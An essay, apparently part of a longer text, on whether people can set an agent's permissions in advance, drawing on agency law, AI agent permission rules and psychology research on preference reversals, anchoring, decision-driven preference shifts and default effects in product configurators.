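# Can principals specify an agent's permissions before knowing what situations will arise?

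## What it means to give permission in advance

Delegating a task means letting someone else act on one's behalf, usually after telling them what they may and may not do. In January, a manager in Berlin who is attending a conference in Lisbon in March might tell her assistant to book her a flight for under €400. Most of the time, that instruction is enough. The assistant finds a direct flight on the right day for €310 and books it.

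But suppose only two flights have seats left. One costs €390 and requires a night on a bench at Madrid airport, and the other is direct and costs €405. The manager's instruction permits the first, which would make her furious, and rules out the second, which she would very probably have taken. Or suppose the assistant has already booked, but the airline has oversold the flight and offers €250 to anyone who agrees within the hour to travel the next morning instead. The price limit the manager set in January doesn't help her assistant decide in March whether she should miss the first session of the conference.

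She might have done better in January with a longer or cleverer instruction. Patients who write down what treatment they would want face the same question of how much a better instruction would help, as do legislatures, employers, phone owners and, lately, people who give an AI system access to their inbox.

### Principal, agent and permission

The standard terms, "principal" and "agent", come from law. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of US common law, defines agency as arising when two people agree that one, the agent, will act for the other, the principal, who keeps control over how the agent acts. DeMott (2015), in *Defining agency and its scope*, describes such an agent as an extension of the principal, whereas some other fiduciaries, such as trustees, are substitutes. The principal can send new instructions at any time, and the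 agent has to interpret earlier ones as the principal would want when the agent acts.

In the wider sense used here, a principal is a person or organization, and an agent is whoever or whatever acts on the principal's behalf. The assistant, a relative who decides for an unconscious patient, and an AI system with a credit card are all agents. Software has no legal duty of loyalty, but the person who instructs it has much the same problem as the manager.

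A permission is the principal's answer to the question whether the agent may take a given action in a given situation. The possible answers are allow, forbid and ask me. One can write this as a function:

P(action, situation) = allow, forbid or ask

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a set of test scenarios for AI agents, has two examples that show why both inputs matter. In the first, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files in the Downloads folder. The agent can reasonably move a thumbnail to the Trash, where the user can recover it for 30 days, but the user may well want a say before the agent deletes it permanently. In the second, the agent moves a meeting to 3 PM. It has permission if the user has just asked for the move, but its permission is at least doubtful if the user asked only for a review of tomorrow's conflicts.

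Computer security has a formal version of the same idea. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014), writing for the US standards agency NIST, define attribute-based access control as a method that decides whether to allow a request by comparing a policy with the attributes of the requester, the object, the operation and, in some cases, the surrounding conditions. Principals also want different policies. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, imagine a product whose maker lets it send passport details only to recognized airlines. That policy doesn't suit a traveller who wants to use a specialty booking service, or one who never wants to share a passport number.

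The table is too large to fill in one cell at a time. If a traveller cares about ten yes-or-no features of a booking (direct or not, refundable or not, before 7 AM or not, and so on), there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 situations for every action. With twenty features there are more than a million. Principals therefore write rules that each cover many cells, and the rules overlap. The manager may have said both "direct flights under €400 are fine" and "never that airline again", and someone has to decide which rule takes priority. The AI company Anthropic uses a fixed order for its coding agent, Claude Code. The program checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, so a broad prohibition overrides a narrower allowance. Under that order, the manager does not fly with the airline, even if it offers a direct flight under €400.

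Pochampally distinguishes asking for a fact, as in "Which of the two files do you mean?", from asking for permission, as in "May I permanently delete this file?" An agent may need permission even when it knows all the facts. For example, a human assistant who calls her manager for the manager's passport number needs information, but if she already has the number and calls to check whether she may give it to an unfamiliar website, she needs permission.

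### Rules, learned intent and deferral

In rule-based authorization, the principal writes down the permissions before the situation arises, and the agent, or some mechanism around the agent, applies them as written. DeMott describes a pure example from the travel business. Customers of Priceline's "Name Your Own Price" service entered their dates, an area, a minimum star rating and a price. Priceline then searched its own inventory and told the customer whether it had accepted the bid and, if so, which hotel it had booked. Customers later sued over a practice that none of those fields covered. Priceline accepted a bid only when it could get the room for less, and it kept the difference without telling them.

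Advance consent has legal force. DeMott calls the authority behind an agent's dealings "an advance expression of the principal's will", which can bind the principal to a deal she no longer wants. This is hard on the principal, but it also allows a hotel to take a booking from an assistant without checking with the employer.

With software, it also matters whether the program or the model applies the rule. Anthropic notes that the Claude Code program enforces permission rules, whereas instructions to the model only shape what the model tries to do. Similarly, telling the travel assistant to stay under €400 is different from giving him a payment card with a €400 limit. The card will block the €405 flight whatever he thinks of it, but it will also allow the night in Madrid.

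Learned intent is the agent's own estimate of what the principal would permit, drawn from instructions, past decisions and context. It is similar to implied authority in law, which covers acts that are necessary or incidental to the task. In an example from Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a teaching text, Paul hires Adam to buy first-edition gaming books. Adam may sign a purchase contract, although Paul never mentioned signing anything, but not if the seller has slipped in a clause sending Paul's unrelated claims over childhood bullying to arbitration. Adam's authority depends on how a reasonable person in his position would understand Paul's wishes when Adam decides how to act.

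The assistant looking at the €405 flight can consider that the manager probably chose €400 as a round number, that she has paid more before to avoid a stopover, and that she has to give a talk the next morning. All of this is evidence about how she would answer if he asked her, and he might reasonably act on it. But he can only estimate her answer if she has one, or would give the same one however he asked the question.

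Deferral means leaving a decision to a human when it arises. A principal can arrange this beforehand with a rule ("ring me before you book anything with a stopover"), or the agent can defer when no rule applies and it is unsure of its guess. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, points out that an "ask" rule only postpones a decision, though it looks like one made in advance, because every action it covers comes back to the user. A manager who answers "ask me" to everything still has to make every decision and has delegated only the work of carrying them out.

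In practice, people mix the methods. The manager sets a rule for the price, lets her assistant choose the departure time based on her habits, and expects a phone call about the oversold flight.

### Why a permission written in January can fail in March

Sometimes the manager did not foresee the situation. The airline's €250 offer is a clear example, because none of her instructions apply to it. The night in Madrid is less obvious. Her price limit does cover that ticket, but following it leads to a choice she would have rejected even in January, had anyone described the bench to her. In both cases, more thought or a longer list of rules would have helped. How much they help depends on how many such cases there are and how similar they are.

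In other cases she foresaw the situation and then changed her mind. Suppose that in January she tells her assistant always to book the first flight of the day, which is how she has travelled for years. In February she takes three 6 AM flights in a row and decides she has had enough. The January rule accurately described what she wanted then, but it is now out of date. Better drafting would not have prevented the problem, though an expiry date might have.

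These two causes are not perfectly distinct. If the manager had said "the first flight of the day, unless I've been flying a lot", the rule would have covered her situation in February. We can redescribe many changes of preference as conditions that the principal forgot to mention, but doing so is useful only where she could have predicted how she would react.

The third possibility is that the manager had no preference to record. She has never thought about refunds, and two direct flights are available under the limit, one at €340 with no refund and one at €395 with the right to cancel. Which ticket she gets depends on how her assistant words the question. If he asks, "May I spend €55 more so that you can cancel?", she says no because that sounds like a waste, and she gets the €340 ticket. If he asks, "May I give up your right to cancel, to save €55?", she says no because that sounds reckless,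 and she gets the €395 ticket.

Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, makes this point more generally. He argues that people often construct a preference when asked for it, rather than revealing one they already had, as is usually assumed. He came to this view largely through laboratory work on preference reversals, in which people choose one option but put a higher price on the other. He has in mind choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, houses and surgical treatments. A constructed preference therefore depends on how the question is put. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, suggest how this might work for political opinions. On their account, most people have reasons on both sides of an issue and answer from whichever come to mind when someone asks. The manager dislikes both waste and being trapped, and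 her assistant's phrasing brings one or the other to mind.

If that is her situation, neither a longer list of rules nor an expiry date will help. She can write a rule about refunds in January, but it will only record her reaction to the wording that she, or whoever drew up the form, happened to use.

### Telling the causes apart

Gaps in coverage are the easiest to find, because one can check each situation that came up against the rules. If no rule applies, as with the airline's offer, the principal did not provide for the case, and one can establish this without knowing what she wanted. If a rule applies but gives an absurd result, one has to ask her about the case. A manager who says "obviously not" to the bench in Madrid probably held the same view of benches in January.

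Researchers can detect a change of mind by asking the same question again later. This is done in research on living wills, in which people set out what treatment they would want if they could no longer speak for themselves. Two rounds are not enough because, as Zaller and Feldman note, two answers from each person cannot separate a real change from random fluctuation. Four rounds begin to show the difference. A traveller who has come to dislike early flights answers allow, forbid, forbid, forbid, while one who is wavering might answer allow, forbid, allow, allow. In a large group, if people only waver around a fixed leaning, their January answers match their December answers about as often as their February ones, whereas if their views are really changing, the match gets worse as the interval grows.

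A changed answer does not necessarily mean that the person had no preference. Slovic quotes Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler's comparison of one view of values to body temperature. On that view, the value exists and people report it as best they can, sometimes wrongly. Two thermometer readings can differ even if the patient's temperature has not changed. Suppose the manager would allow an early flight nine times out of ten, whenever anyone asked. If she is asked twice, the chance of two different answers is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. About eighteen of a hundred managers like her would seem to have changed their minds, though each has a strong and steady leaning. Someone who tosses a coin each time would give two different answers 50% of the time, which Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, give as the practical maximum for a question with two answers.

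Political scientists have argued for decades about what causes such flips. Philip Converse held in 1964 that many respondents have no real attitude and answer almost at random to oblige the interviewer. Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, blamed vague questions. For example, a manager asked about "early" flights may think of 6 AM one month and 8 AM the next. Jenke and King propose "intrinsic human stochasticity", a randomness in people's answers that remains even when they know what they want and the question is good.

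Jenke and King also say that a clean repeat test requires that nothing relevant has changed between the two rounds, that respondents don't remember the first round, and that those who drop out are as changeable as those who stay. The first two conditions are hard to meet together, because a long interval helps people forget but also gives circumstances time to change.

Random assignment gets around much of this. Suppose we randomly split a thousand travellers into two equal groups. We ask the first whether they would spend €55 more for the right to cancel, and the second whether they would give up that right to save €55. Say 40% of the first group and 70% of the second end up with the refundable ticket. The groups should be alike in their tastes and in how much they waver, and a 30-point gap is far too large to be luck, so it comes from the wording. If the wording never pushes anyone away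 from the answer it favours, 40% want the refundable ticket either way, 30% want the cheap one either way, and for 30% the outcome depends on the question. If some people do react against the wording, the share whose outcome depends on the question is larger than 30%.

The same design works with defaults. Half of the travellers see a booking page with one ticket already selected, and the rest see the other ticket selected. A gap between the groups is harder to interpret in this case, because a traveller with a settled preference may still leave the preselected ticket alone to save effort, or may take it as the company's advice. Even with wordings, the two questions have to describe the same choice, or people may be responding to a real difference between them. Finding no gap does not establish that preferences are settled. If a thousand people answered by tossing coins, they would split about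 evenly under both wordings, and only asking them again would reveal that their answers were random.

The method also leaves some individuals unclassified. If the wording drives nobody away from the answer it favours, a traveller who chooses the refundable ticket after hearing the question that discourages it would also have chosen it after the other question. But a traveller who gives the answer the wording favours may or may not have had a settled view. This is true of the manager, who said no to spending €55 more. Her assistant cannot find out by asking her the other question a minute later, because she has already heard the first.

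## Laboratory evidence that preferences form when people are asked

The manager whose ticket depended on her assistant's wording is invented. Psychologists have often used small gambles to test whether real people behave like her, because an experimenter can describe a gamble completely in one line.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed students pairs of bets like this one:

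- Safe bet: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- Long shot: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

The expected value of a bet is its average result over many plays. Here the two are almost identical:

- Safe bet: 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95
- Long shot: 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94

In the first experiment, 173 students saw pairs of bets, each with a safe bet and a long shot, and said which they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets again one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell a ticket to play each. Students who preferred the safe bet should have asked more for it, but they priced the long shot higher about 83% of the time. When they had chosen the long shot, they priced the safe bet higher only about 6% of the time. The students were not indifferent when they chose. They rated the strength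 of their preferences at 2.94 on average, on a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), and the ratings were just as high for choices they later contradicted.

That experiment involved no real money. In a later one, 14 students played for real winnings after long individual instructions. They made each choice three times, with a reminder of their earlier answers before the last. In 56% of the cases where they chose the safe bet, they still put a higher price on the long shot. Lichtenstein and Slovic published the transcript of an interview with one student who chose the safe bet all three times. He priced it at 400 points each time, but priced the long shot at 500, 650 and 550.

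Suppose the experimenter owns both bets. She sells the student the long shot for 550 points, the last price he gave. She then swaps it for the safe bet, which he prefers, and buys that back for 400. He has lost 150 points and owns neither bet, and she can repeat the trades. Economists call such a person a money pump. The experimenters interviewed 11 of the 14 students and tried to talk them out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three did so after hearing about the money pump. Two refused, insisting that both answers reflected how they felt.

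The student with the 400-point price would pass the repeat test described earlier, because he gave the same answer every time the experimenter asked him to choose and put the bets in the same order every time she asked for prices. The conflict appears only when the experimenter changes the type of question.

Careless answers could produce some reversals, so Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether carelessness could explain all of them. Suppose each student truly prefers one bet in each pair, the safe one with probability p, but sometimes makes a mistake when choosing or pricing. We can then calculate p from how often each combination of choice and price order occurred. In the first experiment this gives p(1 − p) = 0.295, but p(1 − p) can never exceed 0.25, its value at p = ½, so no value of p fits. Even at p = ½, the closest value, mistakes would produce both kinds of reversal equally often,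 whereas 42.5% of all the students' responses were reversals of the first kind and 3.1% were of the second.

The result also held for people who were not students. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972) reports an experiment in a Las Vegas casino, where a professional dealer ran the game and 44 people completed 53 games with chips they had bought themselves. The players included a mathematician, a sheep rancher and seven casino dealers. They chose the safe bet 229 times from the favourable pairs, and in 185 of those cases (81%) they priced the long shot higher. The stakes were modest, since most played for five cents a chip, but the largest loss was $82.75.

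The casino game also included bets that lose money on average. Players undervalued the ones with a large possible loss. In 76% of the cases where a player had chosen such a bet over its safer partner, he then valued it below that partner. If players had merely been asking high prices to keep playing, they would have overvalued the losing bets too.

### Why a reversal matters

Procedure invariance is the assumption that equivalent ways of measuring a preference, such as choosing and pricing, should put the options in the same order. Slovic explains why a reversal conflicts with it. If invariance holds, the student's price for a bet is the sum he finds exactly as good as the bet. He priced the safe bet at 400 points and the long shot at 550, yet he prefers the safe bet. It follows that he prefers 400 points to 550, which is absurd. Either his preferences are circular, or pricing and choosing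 do not measure the same thing.

Slovic, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman separated these explanations in 1990. Only 10% of the reversals they observed came from circular preferences. The other 90% were failures of procedure invariance, mainly because people overpriced the long shot. When offered a choice between the bet and the price they had named for it, they preferred the money.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think this happens because a person setting a price starts from the amount she could win, $16 in the first example, and lowers it too little to account for the odds. A person choosing between two bets has no such starting point and can compare them feature by feature. Money prizes may also weigh more when the answer is in money. Slovic reports that reversals fell from 41% to 24% when some of the prizes were things like cinema passes and dinners. The match between prize and price does not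 explain the many reversals that remained.

The difference between pricing and choosing matters for delegation because a principal who sets a spending limit is naming a price, while one who approves a particular purchase is making a choice. If people value tickets the way they value bets, a manager could set a limit for refundable fares in January and reject a fare below it in March without having changed her mind or overlooked anything.

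The experimenters deliberately built pairs that were close in value and differed sharply in kind, so the 81% is not an estimate of the share of everyday decisions that would reverse. Slovic notes that later researchers also found a substantial proportion of reversals when the expected values differed, but people would presumably favor a bet that is better in every respect under either question.

### Arbitrary starting points and orderly answers

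Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, tested how much an irrelevant number could change what people would pay. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard, and asked whether they would buy each one for the dollar amount formed by the last two digits of their Social Security number. The students then stated the most they would pay for each product, knowing that either answer might lead to a real purchase. For the keyboard, the fifth of the class with the lowest numbers offered $16 on average, and the fifth with the highest offered $56. Psychologists call a number an anchor when it shifts later answers towards it.

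The students' relative valuations were much steadier. More than 95% of them valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the highly rated wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues call this pattern coherent arbitrariness, in which the first valuation is largely arbitrary and later ones are consistent with it. They suggest that people have a range of acceptable prices instead of a single figure. If a woman would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for an ordinary bottle, she has no clear answer to an offer at $25. But once she has accepted, she knows that a better bottle must be worth more than $25.

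The keyboard result could mean that students did not know what keyboards cost or how much they would use one. So Ariely and colleagues used an unpleasant noise played over headphones, which people could experience in full before pricing it. They asked some participants whether they would hear it again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. Then everyone stated the payment they would require for noises of different lengths. The first group asked for 40 cents on average and the second for 60. Both groups demanded more for longer noises, and the gap between them did not close over nine rounds.

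In a further experiment with 44 students, the first anchor had more influence than the latest one. Half heard three different noises paired with offers of 10, 50 and 90 cents, in that order, and the other half heard them with the offers reversed. For the third noise, those who had started at 10 cents and had just considered an offer of 90 asked for 45 cents, while those who had started at 90 and had just considered 10 asked for 63.

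These results make consistency a poor test of whether a set of instructions reflects what the principal wants. A manager might allow €400 for Lisbon, €500 for Athens and €900 for New York, and defend each limit by comparing it with the others. All three could still be too low because the manager happened to see €400 in an advertisement before setting them.

Researchers disagree about how strong anchors are, though. *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (Maniadis, Tufano and List, 2014) repeated one of the noise experiments and concluded that it had failed to replicate. *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2013), a blog post written before that paper appeared in print, replied that its data were entirely consistent with the original. Another team, quoted in the blog post *Replicating anchoring effects*, found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries.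 The best summary is *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020), a meta-analysis of 53 studies. It found a moderate overall effect, smaller than the early reports, and no discernible difference when participants were paid for their answers. Anchors do affect the prices people give, but a threefold gap like the one for keyboards is therefore probably exceptional.

### Preferences that shift to support a decision

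The experiments so far compare answers to different questions, but Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, followed the same people before, during and after a decision. They first asked 28 students to rate features of a job, such as a cubicle or a long commute, from −5 to +5. The students then chose between two imaginary job offers. One had a private office, an 18-minute commute, little holiday and pay $600 below the industry average. The other had a cubicle, a 35-minute commute, more holiday and pay $800 above the average.

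By the time they decided, the students saw the chosen job's features as better, and the rejected job's as worse, than they had at the start. Simon and colleagues combined the ratings into one score for how far the ratings favoured the chosen job. The score rose from 0.41 at the start to 0.95 at the decision. A week later it was 0.10, not significantly different from the starting score.

The researchers repeated the study with 82 students and added a second pair of jobs. For that pair, the score rose from 0.84 to 1.56, then fell to 1.01 after ten minutes. For the first pair, students who chose the better-paid job still held their inflated ratings after about 15 minutes, while the ratings of those who chose the other job had faded. The researchers could not explain why the first group's ratings persisted.

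Simon and colleagues attribute the shift to constraint satisfaction, a process in which the parts of a problem adjust to one another until they fit. How a person rates the commute affects which job she leans towards, and her leaning affects how she rates the commute. This continues until one job is far enough ahead for her to choose it with confidence. The process exaggerated the students' existing preferences but did not reverse them. The jobs were imaginary and the samples small, so the exact times matter less than the pattern.

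If the pattern holds more widely, just after a hard decision is a bad time to write a general rule. A manager who has just saved €55 by giving up the right to cancel may tell her assistant that refunds never matter. By the following week, she may again think they matter somewhat.

Ariely's anchors lasted through a session, while Simon's shifts faded within minutes. Memory may explain the difference. A participant who has just named a price for one noise can remember it and use it to price the next, whereas a student rating commutes for a new job search has no earlier figure to stay consistent with. Weber and Johnson make a similar argument in *Constructing Preferences from Memory*. They argue that people retrieve what they can of their preferences from memory, rather than building them from nothing each time, and that being asked can change what is there. They cite research in which asking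 people once whether they intended to buy a computer raised purchases by about a third over the following months.

### Was there a preference to find?

Itamar Simonson, who studies consumer choice, argued in 2008 that people also have inherent preferences, which exist before anyone asks about them. For example, someone may be disposed to love a kind of phone that nobody has invented yet. She can't report that preference now, and the wording of a question could sway her choice between two descriptions of such phones. Once she has used one, how much she likes it will depend much less on the wording. On this view, laboratory studies exaggerate how much people construct their preferences when asked, because the studies have them compare options on paper.

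Some of Ariely's own results fit this view. In one experiment, participants' Social Security numbers affected how much money they demanded to listen to a noise, but not where they ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or dropping an ice cream. They seem to have known how unpleasant the noise was but not how much money would make up for it.

Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, point to a difficulty with the idea that trial and error merely uncovers what people like. Most people prefer light, sweet beers at first and come to like bitter ones later, so drinking beer seems to change the preference. Simonson could reply that they were disposed to acquire the taste all along. That may be true, but it would not help someone who has to specify, before trying any beer, which ones she will want over the next ten years.

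The economist Charles Plott takes a similar position with a clearer test. His "discovered preference" hypothesis holds that people have consistent preferences but need practice, incentives and feedback to find them, so their early answers in an unfamiliar task are full of mistakes. Slovic recounts that in 1979 Plott and David Grether set out to discredit the work on preference reversals as it applied to economics. They controlled for thirteen possible flaws, including that the experimenters were psychologists, and the reversals remained. In the 1990s, other researchers eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

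Those markets show that people can learn to stop contradicting themselves, but not that they discover preferences they already had. Someone who keeps losing money can remove the contradiction by changing either her choice or her price. A better test is to give groups different anchors and see whether their bids become similar with experience. Ariely and colleagues did this with 53 students, who bid against one another in small groups to be paid for listening to the noise. Bids within most groups drew closer together over nine rounds, but the high-anchor and low-anchor groups stayed apart. Students earned an average of 59 cents per noise in the high-anchor groups and 8 cents in the low-anchor groups. This is evidence against the idea that people discover existing preferences, at least over 25 minutes and for a good with no outside price. Years of buying flights might do more to bring people's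 valuations together.

McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018), in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*, accept that people construct preferences but deny that this is a fault. Nobody needs a ready-made value for every possible object, and the way a question is put often contains information that a sensible person would use. For example, people are more likely to call a half-filled container "half empty" if it used to be full, so a listener who reacts differently to "half empty" and "half full" may be responding to a real clue about how full it was before.

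McKenzie and Sher's best evidence concerns two job candidates. One has a grade average of 3.8 and has written 10 programs in a fictitious computer language, and the other has an average of 3.1 and has written 70. People who see only one candidate offer the first a higher salary than the second, but people who see both offer the second more. This looks like a preference reversal. McKenzie and Sher asked participants how many programs a typical applicant had written, and found that the estimates depended on which candidates the participants had seen. When they gave these estimates to new participants who each judged a single candidate, the same reversal appeared. Seeing the 10 gives people some reason to think that 70 is a lot, which they cannot tell from seeing 70 alone.

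SIPS's *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a conference presentation, reports a replication, with 403 participants, of three studies in which people who judged options separately rated the lesser one higher. The effect appeared in all three, at 0.99, 0.32 and 0.76 standard deviations, compared with 0.70, 0.74 and 0.97 originally. There was weaker support for the expected reversal, in which people who judge the options side by side rate the greater one higher.

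McKenzie's account works less well for the gambles, because the students knew every prize and probability and learned nothing new about the bet from being asked for a price. It also has trouble explaining the effect of Social Security numbers, which participants knew to be irrelevant. But Li and colleagues found that anchors had larger effects when they were not random, as we would expect if people partly treat a number as a hint. So people sometimes, but not always, have good reason to let the question affect their answer. Even a reasonable inference can be wrong if the hint is misleading, as it may be when an assistant words a question carelessly.

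### What makes preferences settle

Hoeffler and Ariely tested which kinds of experience make preferences more stable. They divided 84 students into four groups and familiarized each with a set of annoying noises in a different way. The noises varied in loudness, length and the reward for listening. One group only read descriptions, and another also heard the noises. A third made easy choices between noises that differed only in reward. The fourth made trade-offs, such as accepting a louder noise for a higher reward. Everyone then chose one noise from each of 45 pairs of new noises, and afterward rated them all. The researchers counted how often students had chosen a noise that they later rated below the alternative.

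These contradictions became less frequent with practice in every group except the one that had begun with hard choices, where the trend was not significant. Hoeffler and Ariely take this to mean that hard choices had already stabilized preferences. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the total number of contradictions did not differ significantly in their planned comparisons. More clearly, students who had made easy choices felt surer of their preferences than those who had made hard ones. A manager who has approved fifty obvious bookings may likewise feel sure of her preferences in flights, although she has never had to weigh a stopover against a late arrival.

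In another of their studies, 39 students made twelve choices from sets of three microwave ovens, described only by price, capacity and power, and then rated all the ovens. In the first six rounds, 60% of their choices contradicted the later ratings, and in the last six, 49% did. Random choices would contradict the ratings about two-thirds of the time. Practice therefore helped, but contradictions remained common even though the appliance was familiar and the descriptions were simple.

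Preference construction is strongest when people face unfamiliar options, must give up one thing they value for another, and get no feedback on how earlier choices turned out. It is weak when they know the options well, when one is clearly better, or when they have lived with the results of similar decisions. A frequent flyer who always asks for an aisle seat probably has a stable preference for one, so her assistant can treat it as a rule.

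The same rule can also be reliable in some cases and arbitrary in others. The manager would refuse a €2,000 fare to Lisbon and happily pay €60, however her assistant phrased the question. But she set her limit at €400, and she might have set it at €500 if the first fare she saw in January had been €450.

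## Product configurators and the default option

When the manager set the €400 limit, she answered one question about a trip she had not yet taken. Someone who orders a new car through a product configurator on the maker's website answers many questions about a car that nobody has built yet, from the engine and the paint to the style of the gearshift. Becker and Fargier explain that the configurator's software represents the product as a list of attributes whose values the user chooses, within constraints on what is compatible and available.

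Most configurators also set a default for each attribute, which the buyer gets if she chooses nothing else. *The Effect of Default Options on Choice* (Herrmann, Landwehr and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a racing bike that comes with Shimano Ultegra gear levers unless the buyer picks others. The defaults give her a complete, working bike even if she has no opinion about gear levers.

A permissions template has much the same layout. The manager could fill in a form with a line for each feature of a booking, such as "non-refundable fares: allow, forbid or ask", with one answer already selected. Medical treatment forms and AI coding tool settings have defaults too. The car buyer's task is easier because she is describing one object she will soon see and pay for, while the manager is describing her wishes for every trip her assistant might book. If the layout of the page affects what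 people order even when they are spending thousands of their own money, it probably affects the permissions they choose.

### The same questions in a different order

Economists often treat the value of a product as the sum of the values of its parts. For a car with eight attributes, and with the price of each option already subtracted from its value, this gives

U(car) = u₁(interior colour) + u₂(exterior colour) + … + u₈(gearshift)

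A buyer who knows all eight values gets the best car by choosing the best option on each line. The order of the lines doesn't matter, because a sum is the same in any order.

Levav, Heitmann and colleagues (2010), in *Order in Product Customization Decisions*, tested this in three field experiments with made-to-measure suits and cars. One was a framed field experiment, in which people do a realistic task but know they are being studied. The other two were natural field experiments, in which customers shop as usual and don't know about the study. The researchers changed only the order of the questions. Some people started with the attributes that had the most options and worked down to those with the fewest, and the others did the reverse.

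*A Better Choosing Experience* (Iyengar and Agrawal, 2010) describes the car study, which Sheena Iyengar helped conduct. Customers of a German carmaker made eight design choices with 144 options in total. One group started with 56 interior colours and 26 exterior colours and finished with four decor styles and four gearshifts. After two decisions, these buyers had faced 82 options, while buyers who chose in the reverse order had faced eight and did not pass 82 until the seventh decision.

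The buyers who started with the colours considered every option carefully at first, but soon tired and settled for the defaults. They were also less satisfied with their cars. The order of the choices affected the designs of both the suits and the cars, and the prices of the cars. Levav and colleagues trace these effects to how likely people were to accept the default. Whether a tired buyer spends more or less therefore depends on what the default costs. A seller who knows this can put the long lists of options first and an expensive default near the end.

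The gearshift question is the clearest case. Both groups saw the same four gearshifts, and a buyer with a settled preference should have chosen the same one whether the question came first or last. So some buyers probably had no settled preference, or had one but no longer cared enough to act on it.

### Moving the default

The order of the questions affects how often people accept a default, but sellers can also change the default itself. Herrmann and colleagues changed it in a simulated configurator for racing bikes. Sales increased when they moved the default for one feature, such as the wheels, from the lowest level to the highest. Sales of the levels near the default also increased, so the default influenced even some people who rejected it.

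Park, Jun and MacInnis (2000), in *Choosing What I Want Versus Rejecting What I Do Not Want*, compared people who added extras to a basic model with people who deleted extras from a fully equipped one. Those who deleted extras ended up with more of them and spent more on them. The gap was larger when the researchers asked people to anticipate regretting their choices. However, starting from the full model seemed to put off people who had little interest in buying the product.

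Real car buyers behaved similarly. *Nudge Your Customers Toward Better Choices* (Goldstein, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment with customers of a leading European carmaker. When the configurator started from a car loaded with features instead of the cheapest version, the sale price rose by over $1,500 and customers were no less satisfied. We can't tell from satisfaction alone which group got the car it wanted. The loaded default may have helped buyers discover features they liked, but those who started from the basic car were presumably content to do without some of those features.

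### Why people keep the default

Researchers usually give three explanations for why people keep the default option: it saves effort, they take it as a recommendation, and they don't want to lose something they already seem to have (Donkers, Dellaert and colleagues, 2020, *Preference Dynamics in Sequential Consumer Choice with Defaults*).

The simplest explanation is that keeping the default saves the effort of deciding and clicking. This does not easily account for the extra sales near the default in the bike study, because a customer who has changed the wheels has already made the effort to choose. Polak, Herrmann and colleagues (2008), in *Die Macht des Defaults*, suggest that a default may act as an anchor, like the Social Security numbers in Ariely's experiments.

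Loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, fits the study by Park and colleagues well. Someone who starts from the full model thinks of giving up the heated seats, while someone who starts from the basic model thinks of giving up money. But the explanation applies only when the options run from worse to better, and many people would not see a change from silver paint to blue as a loss.

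If people treat the default as advice, their beliefs about who chose it and why should affect whether they keep it. Dieckmann, Wentzel and Mendl-Heinisch (2020), in *When the First Is Not the Worst*, tested this with 121 people and an imaginary desk chair. Everyone saw the same defaults for the chair's nine attributes. The researchers told one group that they had based the defaults on its stated preferences, a second that the manufacturer had chosen them to simplify the process, and a third that the defaults were random. On average, the first group changed 2.75 of the nine defaults, the second 3.98 and the third 4.65.

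This is good evidence that people respond to where a default comes from, but weaker evidence that they see it as an endorsement. Participants also rated how strongly they thought the manufacturer recommended the starting chair, and their answers did not explain the differences between the groups. Dieckmann and colleagues suggest that their questions may have missed some of what people infer from a default, such as that it is a typical choice. Even the people who thought the defaults were random kept more than four of the nine, but without a group that saw no defaults, we can't tell how many of those options they would have chosen anyway.

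Treating a default as advice can be sensible, as McKenzie and Sher argued about wording. But the value of the advice depends on who gives it, and customers know this. Dieckmann and colleagues cite work by Christina Brown and Aradhna Krishna in which people who had become sceptical of the seller's motives were less likely to choose an option when it was the default.

### Do people run out of mental energy?

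Levav's team gave a fourth explanation for the order effect in *Order in Product Customization Decisions* (2008), a conference version of the work. They argued that people often work out how much they like an option only when they have to decide, and that doing so uses up a limited mental resource, much as exercise tires a muscle. People also use it as though the current decision were nearly the last, even when they can see that more are coming. On this account, a buyer who has just compared 56 colours has little left for the gearshift and takes the default.

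Ego depletion is psychologists' term for the tiring of this supposed muscle. Polman and Vohs (2016) interpret the car and suit results this way, and describe accepting the default as a hallmark of decision fatigue. But the general theory has done badly in replications. Martin Hagger coordinated a test in 23 laboratories in 2016, and Kathleen Vohs herself led one in 36 laboratories, published in 2021, and both found average effects close to zero. Participants did short self-control tasks rather than configuring products, so the results cast more doubt on the proposed mechanism than on the order effect.

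In *Digital Nudging towards Acceptance of Defaults in Product Configuration*, Figl, Zollitsch and Lehrer (2021) randomly assigned 596 people to different orders of choices in an online configurator. As with the cars, people chose defaults more often when the longest lists came first. But they also found the choices less difficult and were more satisfied with them, whereas car buyers who saw the longest lists first had more difficulty and were less satisfied. Figl and colleagues still attribute the extra defaults to depletion. They think the last few decisions, which were easy, shaped people's overall impression and made them less suspicious of the defaults.

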